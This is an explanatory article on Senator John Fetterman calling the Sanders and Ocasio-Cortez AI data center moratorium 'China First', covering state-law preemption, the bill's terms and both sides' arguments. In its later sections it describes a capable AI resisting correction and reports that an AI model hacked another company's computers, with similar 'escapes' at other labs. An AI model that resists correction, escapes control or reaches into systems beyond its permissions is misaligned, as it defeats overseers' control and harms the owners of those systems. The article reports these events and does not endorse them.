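# John Fetterman's "China-First" Criticism of Democrats over AI

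## Fetterman, data centers and two opposite AI moratoriums

John Fetterman, a Democratic United States senator from Pennsylvania, said in May 2026 that his party was becoming "anti-AI". He called its push for a moratorium (a temporary legal halt) "China-first", his label for policies that he says help China more than the United States. His main target was a bill from two leading progressives, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, that would halt construction of AI data centers until national safeguards are in place. These data centers are buildings full of computers that companies use mainly to train and run AI models.

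Fetterman has opposed two different "AI moratoriums" that are easy to confuse. The first, which Republicans tried to pass in 2025, would have loosened regulation by stopping states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. The second, a moratorium on data centers that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose, would tighten it.

### A Democrat at odds with his party

Fetterman began his political career on the Democratic left. From 2006 to 2019 he was mayor of Braddock, a former steel town near Pittsburgh with about 2,000 residents. When he first ran for the Senate, in 2016, he was the only Democrat running statewide in Pennsylvania to endorse Sanders for president. He finished third in the Senate primary. In 2018 Sanders endorsed him for lieutenant governor, and he won. He won a Senate seat in 2022, beating the Republican television doctor Mehmet Oz by five points after a near-fatal stroke during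 the primary campaign.

He had already dropped the word "progressive" by then and ran as "just a Democrat". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Progressives say John Fetterman has abandoned them* that progressives later accused him of abandoning them, while he maintained that he had not changed. The quarrel began in late 2023 over his unreserved support for Israel's war against Hamas, then spread to immigration. Fetterman, whose wife was once an undocumented immigrant, has called himself perhaps the most pro-immigration member of the Senate. But he also called the number of people crossing from Mexico unsustainable and worked with Republicans on the Laken Riley Act, a law on detaining immigrants accused of crimes such as theft.

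Donald Trump's return to the presidency widened the gap between Fetterman and other Democrats. Fetterman visited Trump at Mar-a-Lago, was the only Democrat to vote to confirm Pam Bondi as attorney general, and in 2026 repeatedly cast the only Democratic vote against resolutions to limit the war in Iran. King (2026) reports in *John Fetterman doesn't matter anymore* that Fetterman has ranked as the least loyal Democrat in the Senate on the most widely used measure of party loyalty, which counts votes in which most Democrats oppose most Republicans. In July 2026 Fetterman warned that he could leave the party over its fading support for Israel, though Touchberry (2026) writes in *Fetterman threads the needle with threat to abandon Democrats* that the threat came with "a large asterisk." He has said that he will not become a Republican, citing his support for labor unions and LGBT rights.

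In 2024, 74% of Pennsylvania's registered Democrats viewed Fetterman favorably. By August 2026 only about two in ten did, while his favorable rating among Republicans had risen from 25% to 73%, according to a New York Times poll cited in ABC News' *Sen. John Fetterman's isolation from Democrats grows stark in Pennsylvania* (2026). His term runs until 2029, and he has not said whether he will run for reelection in 2028. Governor Josh Shapiro, a fellow Democrat, said in November 2026 that others were "lining up" to challenge Fetterman in the primary, according to *Democrats are 'lining up' to primary Fetterman in 2028, Shapiro says* (Schroppe, 2026). The midterm elections that month also reduced his leverage. Democrats went from 47 Senate seats to at least 54, so they seldom need his vote.

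Fetterman's suspicion of China is older than most of his long feud with other Democrats, so the feud alone may not explain his complaint about AI. Asked in 2022 to name the greatest foreign threat to the United States, he answered, "I believe China is not our friend." In 2023 he said that the Chinese government should not be able to own American farmland.

### What an AI data center does

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is, at bottom, a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train it, computers feed it fragments of text, have it predict the next fragment, measure how wrong the prediction was, and adjust the parameters slightly to shrink the error. They repeat this trillions of times. Engineers estimate the work with a rule of thumb:

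arithmetic operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of text fragments

Training a model with one trillion parameters, all active at every step, on 20 trillion fragments of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A good AI chip of the 2023 generation sustains perhaps 400 trillion operations a second, so a single chip would need about 9,500 years. A hundred thousand chips working together would finish in five weeks if they could exchange results quickly enough, which is why companies pack them into one building or a cluster of neighboring ones.

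The finished model also needs computers whenever somebody uses it. A single reply takes very little computation compared with training, but a popular service answers an enormous number of requests, and an AI agent working for hours on a programming task produces far more text than an answer to one question.

Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI models. Companies want so much of it because models trained with more compute have so far generally been more capable, and because a company short of compute has to limit how much its customers or researchers can use. Better algorithms and data also let a company get more out of the same chips, so they matter for any estimate of what a construction halt would do.

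The supply of advanced chips and the supply of electricity are the main limits on how fast compute can grow. Only a few firms can manufacture these chips, and the United States restricts their sale to China through export controls. A chip of the 2023 generation, with its share of servers and cooling, draws somewhat more than a kilowatt, close to the year-round average of an American home. A hundred thousand of them therefore use about as much power as 100,000 households, as does a typical AI data center according to the Associated Press report by Daly (2026), *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, and Daly noted that American electricity consumption had already hit a record in 2024.

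Pennsylvania is the country's second-largest energy exporter, and Fetterman's Republican colleague Dave McCormick argued in a joint interview that this made it "uniquely positioned to be the AI energy leader", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Asked about anti-ICE protests, McCormick says 'dehumanizing language' is leading to violence*. A data center needs a site, chips and power, so a company cannot add capacity where the law forbids building, however much money it has. Existing data centers would keep running under a construction halt, and their owners could keep training models in them.

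### The ban on state AI laws

The moratorium proposed in 2025 applied to state AI laws, not construction. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested it at a hearing that May, and House Republicans put it into their large tax and spending bill. The Senate text of June 5 set the moratorium at ten years and tied it to $500 million in new federal broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. A state that wanted a share of the money could not have regulated AI.

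Republicans were passing the bill through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but, under the Byrd Rule, allows only provisions that bear on the budget. The link to money helped the moratorium meet that rule, and the Senate's parliamentarian found that Cruz's version complied. According to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, its opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Cruz then struck a deal with one Republican critic, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who worried about its effect on state laws on child safety and consumer privacy. The deal would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. It fell apart during the overnight session on the bill, and Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in an amendment to strike the whole provision, section 40012.

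At 4:24 a.m. on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the state-law moratorium. The Senate Press Gallery's floor log, *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), lists Thom Tillis, Republican of North Carolina, as the only no. Since the Senate has 100 members, Fetterman must have voted to strike it. So must Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, which is a reason not to read much conviction into anyone's vote that night.

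Supporters of the state-law moratorium had also invoked China, arguing that a patchwork of state and local rules was holding back American firms in their competition with Chinese ones, as WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, reported. Fetterman now cites the same competition in opposing the data center moratorium. Rejecting the argument in the first case and making it in the second is consistent, since a senator may well think that AI companies can operate under fifty sets of state rules but not without new data centers.

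### Preemption after the vote

The state-law moratorium relies on preemption, the constitutional principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can state in a statute that it displaces state rules, or a court can infer this from a conflict between the two. The effect of preemption depends largely on what Congress puts in place of the state rules. The 2025 provision would have suspended state AI rules without creating federal ones to replace them.

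Its backers tried again within months. In November 2025, Republican leaders looked for another bill to carry the language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They settled on the annual defense bill, and Trump endorsed the plan. In a letter to fellow Democrats, Massachusetts senators Markey and Warren (2025) called the proposal a "multi-year holiday from state oversight" for large technology companies. Congress again declined to pass it.

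Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money. He also had his staff draft a request to Congress, which the White House published on March 20, 2026 as *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In the four-page document, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" so that companies would face one light national standard, "not fifty discordant ones", as quoted in eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*. Five days later, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill to stop data center construction.

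At the end of November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were still the executive order, the framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, none of which was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither a president nor an agency has the power to cancel state laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states had kept legislating. In May, however, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a narrower one that mainly requires notice.

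The leading House bill comes from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, so her version has better prospects than it did in the summer.

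### Regulating AI and pausing it

Regulation lets a company keep building and selling AI if it meets certain conditions, while a pause requires it to stop. The FRONTIER Act is regulation because a developer that disclosed its risks, submitted to audits and reported incidents could train as large a model as it liked. Most of the state measures that Markey and Warren wanted to protect are also regulation, including rules on deepfakes (faked images and recordings of real people), algorithmic discrimination and children's online safety. Politicians call such rules guardrails.

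A pause and regulation can overlap. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would lift their halt once the country has safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment, so their pause is partly a means of getting regulation. A rule can also be so demanding that it works as a ban. Both moratoriums also affect data center policy, since Markey and Warren warned that a ban on state AI laws could keep states from dealing with the environmental effects of data centers or with rising electricity prices.

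Still, the meaning of Fetterman's criticism depends on this distinction. A headline saying that he opposes "an AI moratorium" would be true of both his 2025 vote and his 2026 remarks, but readers couldn't tell from it whether he objects to rules for AI or to a halt in building. His record shows no general hostility to regulating technology. In the joint interview with McCormick, broadcast in January 2026, he said that Congress was doing too little about social media and that he would like a ban for children similar to Australia's. He has also worked with Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, on a bill to put mental health warnings on social media platforms.

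A Democrat whom Fetterman criticizes may want audits of AI developers, or may have voted to keep state AI laws, without endorsing a halt to data centers. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill in March 2026, Daly reported that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected the idea of a moratorium and that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

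## What Fetterman said in May 2026, and before and after

In May 2026, Fetterman said his party was becoming "anti-AI", and called its push for a moratorium "lunacy" and the policy "China-first". Only "China-first" has a firm source, a post he wrote in March. It is unconfirmed where he said the other two phrases and what question he was answering.

### The interviews of May 2026

In the first half of May, Fetterman gave at least three interviews about his quarrel with other Democrats. His May 13 interview with Nick Gillespie of the libertarian magazine Reason is the one most likely to be taken for the source of the AI remarks. Gillespie first asked what upset Fetterman so much about his party, which he had accused on Fox News of "an orgy of socialism". In the transcript, published as Reason's *John Fetterman*, Fetterman blamed extremism, citing the mayors of New York and Seattle and Graham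 Platner, a Senate candidate in Maine. When Gillespie reminded him that he had endorsed Sanders in 2016, Fetterman answered that the left's cause then was the minimum wage, but now it was standing with Cuba, Venezuela and the Iranian regime and "becoming more increasingly anti-American, for me."

Fetterman and Gillespie did not discuss AI policy. Fetterman mentioned AI once, in a jab at "AI slop" on social media. Gillespie came closest to the subject near the end, when he asked how a country can reduce the harm from dying industries without preventing the change that renews it. Fetterman called that complicated and went on to praise capitalism. The transcript is machine-generated and contains mistakes, but it is very unlikely to omit a whole exchange about data centers. Mediaite's *Fetterman Warns the Base of the Democratic Party is Becoming ‘Increasingly Anti-American’* and Political Bytes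 (2026) both treated the "anti-American" line as the news.

The interview does show how he saw China that month. He said that China could make Iran hand over its nuclear material immediately if it wanted to, that it was eyeing Taiwan, and that the world was in "a global fight for democracy versus autocracy". When Gillespie asked whether he trusted the Trump administration's account of the war in Iran, he said that he wanted to verify it but trusted it far more than he would ever trust the Iranians, the Chinese or the Russians. A senator with that outlook is likely to ask early on whether any AI policy would help China.

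Five days before the Reason interview, Fetterman said on the television show *Real Time with Bill Maher* that he felt "increasingly lonely" among Senate Democrats. He was referring to disputes over Israel, immigration and government shutdowns, according to Washington Examiner's *Fetterman tells Bill Maher Democrats need to find a better message* (2026), which does not mention AI. Then on May 11, he said on Maher's podcast, *Club Random*, that if Trump came out for ice cream and lazy Sundays, Democrats would hate them, according to Panreck's *Fetterman rips Dems for hating anything Trump does* (2026).

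He had made the same joke on another podcast in March. Fetterman reuses lines he likes, so he may well have repeated "China First" in May, which would explain how a March slogan ended up in a May criticism. "Anti-AI" also sounds like him. He told Gillespie that the party was becoming "increasingly anti-Israel", and Gillespie reminded him that he had also called it anti-men. The wording is therefore plausible, but its meaning depends on the missing context. He could have been criticizing the party's base or its leaders, and "lunacy" could refer to a halt in construction or in AI development.

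The closest match to "lunacy" with a firm date is from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who said on March 25 that a data center moratorium "would be idiocy" (Axios, *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"*, 2026). On May 15, two days after the Reason interview, Deseret News (2026) covered the Democratic split over the bill and quoted Warner's remark but did not mention Fetterman. Fetterman did use the word "lunacy" in a post that August, but he was writing about socialism.

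Calling the push for a moratorium the party's was also an exaggeration in May. The bill's Senate sponsor, Sanders, is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Deseret News reported that the bill had not gained much traction in Congress. At the end of the month, Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) identified five influential progressives setting the confrontational tone on AI and distinguished them from the party's centrists. Axios did describe Sanders as leading a "progressive anti-AI movement", so "anti-AI" was a fair enough label for that wing, at least by the standards of political journalism. It also listed a proposal to collaborate with China on AI safety. That proposal seems an even more natural target for the "China-first" label than a construction halt, but Fetterman had applied the label to the bill.

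### "A moratorium is China First"

Fetterman was already making the China argument in an interview that the technology investors' podcast *All-In* released on March 18, a week before the bill was introduced (transcribed in All-In's *John Fetterman*, 2026). The host had been asking about a national wealth tax and added that Sanders had recently called for a moratorium on building AI data centers. Fetterman replied, "China loves it," and sarcastically suggested that the United States hand the AI race to the Chinese.

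The host agreed, saying it was "so obvious" what would happen. He asked why party leaders supported the idea and whether AI would widen the gap between rich and poor. Fetterman answered neither question. He said that the people behind the idea should win a competitive election before lecturing him, and that they belonged to the same part of the party that had wanted to defund the police and abolish ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. He didn't explain how halting construction would put China ahead, and the host didn't ask.

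Earlier in the same conversation, Fetterman had made a similar argument about the Department of Homeland Security shutdown. Democrats were then withholding votes to fund the department, which includes the federal cybersecurity agency, and he remarked that the shutdown must be "incredible for the Chinese and the Iranians". He evidently had a habit of judging Democratic positions, including those on AI, by how much they would please an adversary.

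On March 25, Fetterman published the post that gave the argument its label. Fox News reported that he attached a screenshot of an Axios headline about the new bill, so the bill was clearly his target. He wrote that America must build "the emerging chassis of AI", presumably meaning the structure on which everything else will rest, and that it could put "appropriate guardrails in place without handing the win on AI to China". He ended the post with "A moratorium is China First."

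The label reverses Trump's slogan "America First". Although it doesn't literally describe what Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want, readers could easily take it as an accusation of disloyalty, because slogans about putting a country first normally express loyalty. On the same day, Warner made the same prediction without using the label, telling Axios that a moratorium "simply means China is going to move quicker".

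Fetterman also endorsed a Republican version of the argument. Doug Burgum, Trump's interior secretary, had warned that a moratorium on data centers would be a "surrender flag" to China. Daly reported on March 25 that Fetterman agreed and had written on X, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China." Surrender goes further than losing a lead because it implies the contest is over. A temporary halt would end the contest only if the United States could not catch up afterward.

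### From one bill to "AI doomsdaying"

In July Fetterman posted against New York's pause on data centers, a state measure unrelated to the bill in Congress. In August he criticized a broader proposal from Sanders to pause AI itself. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked possible Democratic presidential candidates about that proposal and, separately, about a data center moratorium. The two differ because a pause on AI could also stop companies from training models in existing data centers. The possible candidates avoided the question, which makes Fetterman's bluntness unusual among Democrats, though he had much less goodwill in the party to lose.

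On Tuesday, August 18, Governor Shapiro signed an executive order restricting data center development in Fetterman's own state, Pennsylvania. That Saturday, Fetterman responded on X to an article about the AI race between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party. He wrote that AI supremacy and energy dominance underpinned national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fetterman rejects data center and AI ‘doomsdaying’ after Shapiro executive order*. He added, "I reject the political pandering and hyperbole over data centers or AI doomsdaying." He did not name Shapiro in that sentence, but "political pandering" is a more natural charge against a governor than against a warning about AI.

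The sentence combines two kinds of objection. People who oppose a data center usually object to its local effects on electricity bills, water or land. "Doomsdaying" refers to the fear that AI will become catastrophically dangerous, wherever the computers are. Someone may hold either view without the other, and evidence against one does little to weaken the other. For example, a data center that used hardly any water could still train a dangerous model. In March, Fetterman had objected to the moratorium but left open whether the worries behind it were sound. By late August he was dismissing the worries too, or at least the more dramatic ways of expressing them.

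His claim about China changed in the same post. In March he had said that a moratorium would help China. Now he wrote, "China continues to fuel and benefit from our overreaction." With the word "fuel," he went from predicting a policy's effects to alleging a cause of public opinion, which needs separate evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he repeated the allegation on August 31, when he told his followers that China was spreading misinformation.

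That post endorsed comments by Trump, who a few hours earlier had attacked the backlash against data centers and urged communities to "let Data Reign". Trump had also written that China "could not be happier" with the movement against them, according to Columbia Gorge News. Fetterman wrote that nothing was "more damaging to a Democrat than agreeing with Trump AND data centers", but added that "what's right is right". This admission is some evidence against the suspicion that he took up the cause to please voters, though by then his popularity was among Republicans.

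Fetterman had already blamed a whole wing of the party on *All-In*, a week before there was a bill to oppose, so his criticism widened less neatly than the sequence of posts suggests. By August he had begun to criticize state restrictions and warnings about AI in general, and to attribute part of the opposition to China.

Fetterman was still describing AI as a race on September 18, when he spoke by video to an AI summit in Pittsburgh and compared the competition to the American program that built the first atomic bombs, as reported in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Fetterman compares AI race to Manhattan Project* (2026). The comparison conveys how much he thinks is at stake in finishing first, but it fits less well with his impatience about doomsday talk, since many people who fear AI also compare it to nuclear weapons.

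### The guardrails he accepts

The March 25 post is the clearest of these statements on regulation, because in it Fetterman accepts guardrails but rejects a moratorium. He did not mention rules in his answer on *All-In*, in his agreement with Burgum, or in the lines that newspapers quoted from his posts of August 22 and 31. He does not oppose all AI regulation, though the August posts alone could give that impression. In October he and McCormick called for a "bipartisan, country-over-party assessment of the risks of AI", according to Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Senators team up on ‘how to regulate AI’* (2026).

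Fetterman did not say in March which guardrails he considered appropriate, so it is hard to tell how far he is from the bill's sponsors, who also want safeguards. They disagree partly over sequence, since Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want construction to wait for the safeguards and Fetterman wants the two to go ahead together. But the sponsors' safeguards are also very broad. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, they must ensure that AI products are safe, that workers share in the economic gains and that electricity prices do not rise. A senator could support strict safety testing for AI models and still think that the condition on workers sharing the gains might take decades to meet.

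### Replies

Neither Sanders nor Ocasio-Cortez appears to have answered Fetterman directly. Ocasio-Cortez wrote on X, apparently the day after his "China First" post, that politicians, "especially Dems", should pledge not to take money from the AI industry. She warned that those who took it would "lose authority and trust as the public bears the cost". Justin Pearson, a Tennessee state representative running for Congress, publicly agreed with her, according to Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal*. Her appeal to Democrats in general may reflect how she would explain opposition like Fetterman's, but she did not accuse him of taking such money. Whether he had taken any would not affect the strength of the China argument.

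Other criticism was more personal. On September 2, Fetterman defended data centers on CNN after the host, Kasie Hunt, asked about their unpopularity. The reaction was quick and hostile. The headline of Raw Story's *John Fetterman's data center gaffe immediately blows up in his face* (2026) included the taunt that he was "already a lobbyist".

The sponsors had addressed the substance of his objection before he used the phrase "China-First". They announced the bill as a way to stop a global AI race, so they did not accept that the United States must either win or lose one. Deseret News reported that the bill would also restrict American exports to countries without comparable safeguards.

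## The case for a pause made by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Fetterman called "China First", would halt data center construction and ban exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez think the AI race is itself the danger. By the end of 2026, Sanders also wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most mental work.

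### What the bill would halt

The bill counts a facility as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", but doesn't define that phrase or set a minimum size for this test. Regardless of use, it also counts any facility that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks (cabinets of servers) that can each take 20 kilowatts. This second test could include a big scientific computing center that does little AI work. Twenty megawatts would run somewhat fewer than 20,000 AI chips of the 2023 generation, so the largest AI projects are far above the threshold. Adjoining sites under common ownership count as one, so a company couldn't stay below the threshold by splitting a project into smaller buildings.

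The halt would begin on the day the bill became law. Construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites. The bill has no exemption for projects that already have permits.

Existing data centers could keep running, but their owners could not upgrade them. The bill's definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old chips with new ones may well count as upgrading, though the bill doesn't settle this. New chips do much more computation than old ones for the same electricity, so a ban that also covered chip replacement would limit American computing capacity far more than a ban on new buildings alone.

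Enforcement looks weak by comparison. The secretary of energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill contains no fines or prison terms. The secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each data center's finances, jobs, noise, emissions, and energy and water use.

### How the halt would end

To lift the moratorium, Congress would have to enact one or more laws that ensure the following:

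- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, through policies that prevent AI from displacing them and that spread the wealth of AI companies among the public.
- Data centers built or upgraded afterward do not raise consumers' utility bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. They must create union jobs, and the communities they affect must have the power to reject them.

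One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. No agency would certify that the country had met the conditions, so Congress would decide, along with the president, who can sign or veto its bills. A later Congress could legally repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. But repeal would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators who thought the safeguards too weak could keep the moratorium in place.

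The condition about displaced workers is probably the hardest to meet. It is hard to name a major technology that put nobody out of work, and the bill does not specify how much displacement would be acceptable. Critics who expect the "temporary" halt to last many years therefore have a reasonable basis in the text.

### The export ban

The export ban would start on the same day as the construction halt. The secretary of commerce would have to block exports to any country without laws "comparable" to those on the list. The ban would cover chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI data centers, or for training and running AI at scale. It has no expiry date, so it would outlast the construction halt for any country that had not passed such laws.

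The bill does not single out China. Few countries, if any, combine government approval of AI products with wealth sharing and union labor at data centers, so on a strict reading the ban would at first cover most of the world, including American allies. The sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), gives the purpose as promoting "global AI safety coordination". The sponsors presumably expect governments to adopt safeguards in order to get American hardware. How well this would work on China depends on how much China needs that hardware.

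The ban complicates the "China-first" label because it would deny China American AI chips. Fetterman objects to the other half of the bill, which would limit what American companies can build at home.

### Sponsors and status

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 4214, on March 25 without cosponsors. Ocasio-Cortez presented it with him that day but did not introduce the House version until June 24, when nine other Democrats joined her, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). So in May, Sanders was still the bill's only formal sponsor in either chamber.

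By the end of August the House version, H.R. 9442, had 15 Democratic sponsors, including Ocasio-Cortez, as LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows. Neither chamber had done more than send its version to committee. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Who decides about AI

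Sanders's broadest complaint is that a few very rich people are making decisions that belong to the public. In his Wall Street Journal op-ed *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he wrote that billionaires such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are investing in AI to expand their wealth and power. He cited a Quinnipiac poll in which only 5% of Americans thought that people and organizations representing their interests were leading AI development. He blamed Congress's inaction on the AI industry, which he said had spent more than $185 million to prevent regulation. His office said a pause would "give democracy a chance to catch up".

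In the same poll, 74% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 65% opposed new data centers in their own community. A person could hold both views and still oppose a national halt.

Ocasio-Cortez puts more weight than Sanders on harms that have already happened. She points to immigration agents using AI to monitor Americans, sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children, and rising electric bills. Fox News reported that she said at the March press conference that the legislation reflected lessons from the failure to regulate the internet as it grew. Her office's June summary described the first safeguard as protecting "long-term economic and social stability", where Sanders's office had written "the future of humanity". The bill's wording did not change, and she has also spoken of "existential harm", but her case depends less than his on the fear of extinction being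 correct.

### Jobs and electric bills

To argue that AI threatens jobs, the sponsors rely largely on people who build or buy it. The bill quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. It also quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who expected most white-collar work to be automated within 12 to 18 months. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders's office had warned in October 2025 that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. It also reports that in summer 2026 Sanders proposed paying Americans $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies.

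These are forecasts, and executives who sell AI have a commercial reason to make it sound powerful. Suleyman's prediction can be checked in 2027. But the sponsors' argument doesn't require every forecast to be right. If the companies think mass unemployment is a serious possibility, Sanders asks, how will people support their families, and why should Congress let the companies go ahead before it has an answer?

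The sponsors argue that residents near data centers pay, through their utility bills, for a technology whose profits go elsewhere. Sanders wrote that a single data center planned by Meta in Louisiana would use as much electricity as 1.6 million homes. That figure does not show how much data centers raise household bills, which varies from place to place.

At a House committee meeting in July, recorded in her office's *If Anyone Wants to Live Right Next to One* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez asked colleagues who would like to live right next to a data center to raise their hands. She also replied to the suggestion that places unwilling to host data centers should perhaps go without compute, saying that one could say the same about Silicon Valley.

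### The fear of losing control

The sponsors' most serious argument is that AI could escape human control. Developers train a model rather than program its behavior line by line, so they cannot yet reliably tell from its parameters what it will do in a new situation. A model much more capable than its overseers might pursue an aim they never intended and resist correction. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, a figure quoted in the bill. If he is even roughly right, lowering the risk would be well worth a delay of several years.

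The bill also cites the heads of leading AI companies as supporters of a pause. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support one if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei attached a similar condition about other countries. Their statements support an international pause much more than a construction halt in one country. Fetterman shares their concern about whether other countries would pause.

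### Why pause construction?

Fetterman wants guardrails while construction continues, but Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want construction to stop first. They argue that companies can build data centers and release new models faster than Congress can agree on rules, and that by the time it does, the industry may be too large and rich to regulate.

The bill would also change who benefits from delay. At present, a company that dislikes regulation only needs Congress to do nothing. Because the moratorium would last until Congress acts, inaction would keep the company from expanding, and its lobbyists would have a reason to press for a law. The sponsors do not spell this out, but it may be the best explanation for why they don't propose the safeguards alone.

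Data centers are also easier to police than models. An inspector can find a building that draws 20 megawatts but cannot tell from outside what model its computers are training. And rules for models would do nothing about electric bills or noise, which matter a great deal to many opponents of data centers.

A construction halt is an imprecise protection against runaway AI, though, because it would block data centers intended for medical research as well as those intended for building superintelligence. The bill would eventually regulate models directly, since federal approval of AI products is one of the conditions for lifting the halt, but until then companies could still develop and release models.

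### The answer to the China objection

When they announced the bill, the sponsors said it would "stop a global race" to be the first country to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or to build "an AI that destroys the planet". If nobody can control a sufficiently powerful AI, a country gains nothing by building it first. Racing also makes an uncontrollable AI more likely, because each side is tempted to skimp on safety for fear that the other will get ahead. Both sides would then be better off slowing down together, if each could trust the other to do so.

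Fetterman's argument assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI can use it. Much of the disagreement is about how likely that is. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely will worry more about a Chinese lead, while someone who shares Hinton's estimate may worry more about the race. But a person could accept all of Sanders's warning and still want the United States to stay ahead until China agrees to stop, so the warning alone does not justify a halt in one country.

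Sanders has tried to show that cooperation is possible. On April 29, 2026, he chaired a discussion of about 75 minutes at the Capitol, which his guests from China joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). The Chinese speakers were Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, also took part. Xue complained that the international community had been "not very effective" in dealing with threats from AI, Responsible Statecraft reported. Sanders favored an international treaty, which he compared to Cold War nuclear agreements, according to a summary of the coverage by The Guardian (2026).

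Tegmark directly attacked the China objection. Speaking of chatbots that may harm young people, he said it made no sense to "legalize this kind of evil for profit because China", as quoted in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). This is a good reply to anyone who cites China to oppose child-safety rules, since those rules would hardly slow the most advanced research, but it is a weaker defense of halting construction, which might slow that research.

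Sanders's choice of guests drew criticism before the event began. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to inviting foreign nationals to comment on American AI rules, and Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security, according to Particle News. Fox News reported that Xue chairs an AI governance committee backed by China's science ministry and that Zeng also has ties to it. Sanders dismissed the criticism, saying in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) that if Trump could meet with Xi Jinping, leading scientists from the two countries could meet too.

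The guests' official ties matter because neither man can be assumed to speak independently of Beijing. Those ties are also part of the reason to invite them, because scientists without access to the Chinese government would have trouble warning it.

The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* went further than the other critics, alleging that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centers through Sanders. A livestreamed panel is weak evidence for that, and Sanders had begun calling for a moratorium in late 2025, months before the panel.

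Sen. Bernie Sanders kept up the theme in May, when Trump was about to meet Xi in Beijing. His office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* urged the two leaders to let top scientists share technical information and draw up "AI redlines" for dangerous behavior. Neither leader gave the AI race much attention at the summit, according to the Washington Examiner, which is a poor sign for a strategy that needs both of them.

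### From data centers to superintelligence

In August Sanders shifted his focus from data centers to AI models. He wrote to Amodei, Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asking them to "Pause AI development", Common Dreams reported. An OpenAI model had recently hacked into another company's computers, Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes, and scientists had used AI to create new viruses. Sanders reminded the three men of their companies' promises to stop or slow down if the technology advanced faster than its safeguards. The pause he requested would have been voluntary, unlike the one in the March bill, but he said the Senate would act if they did not.

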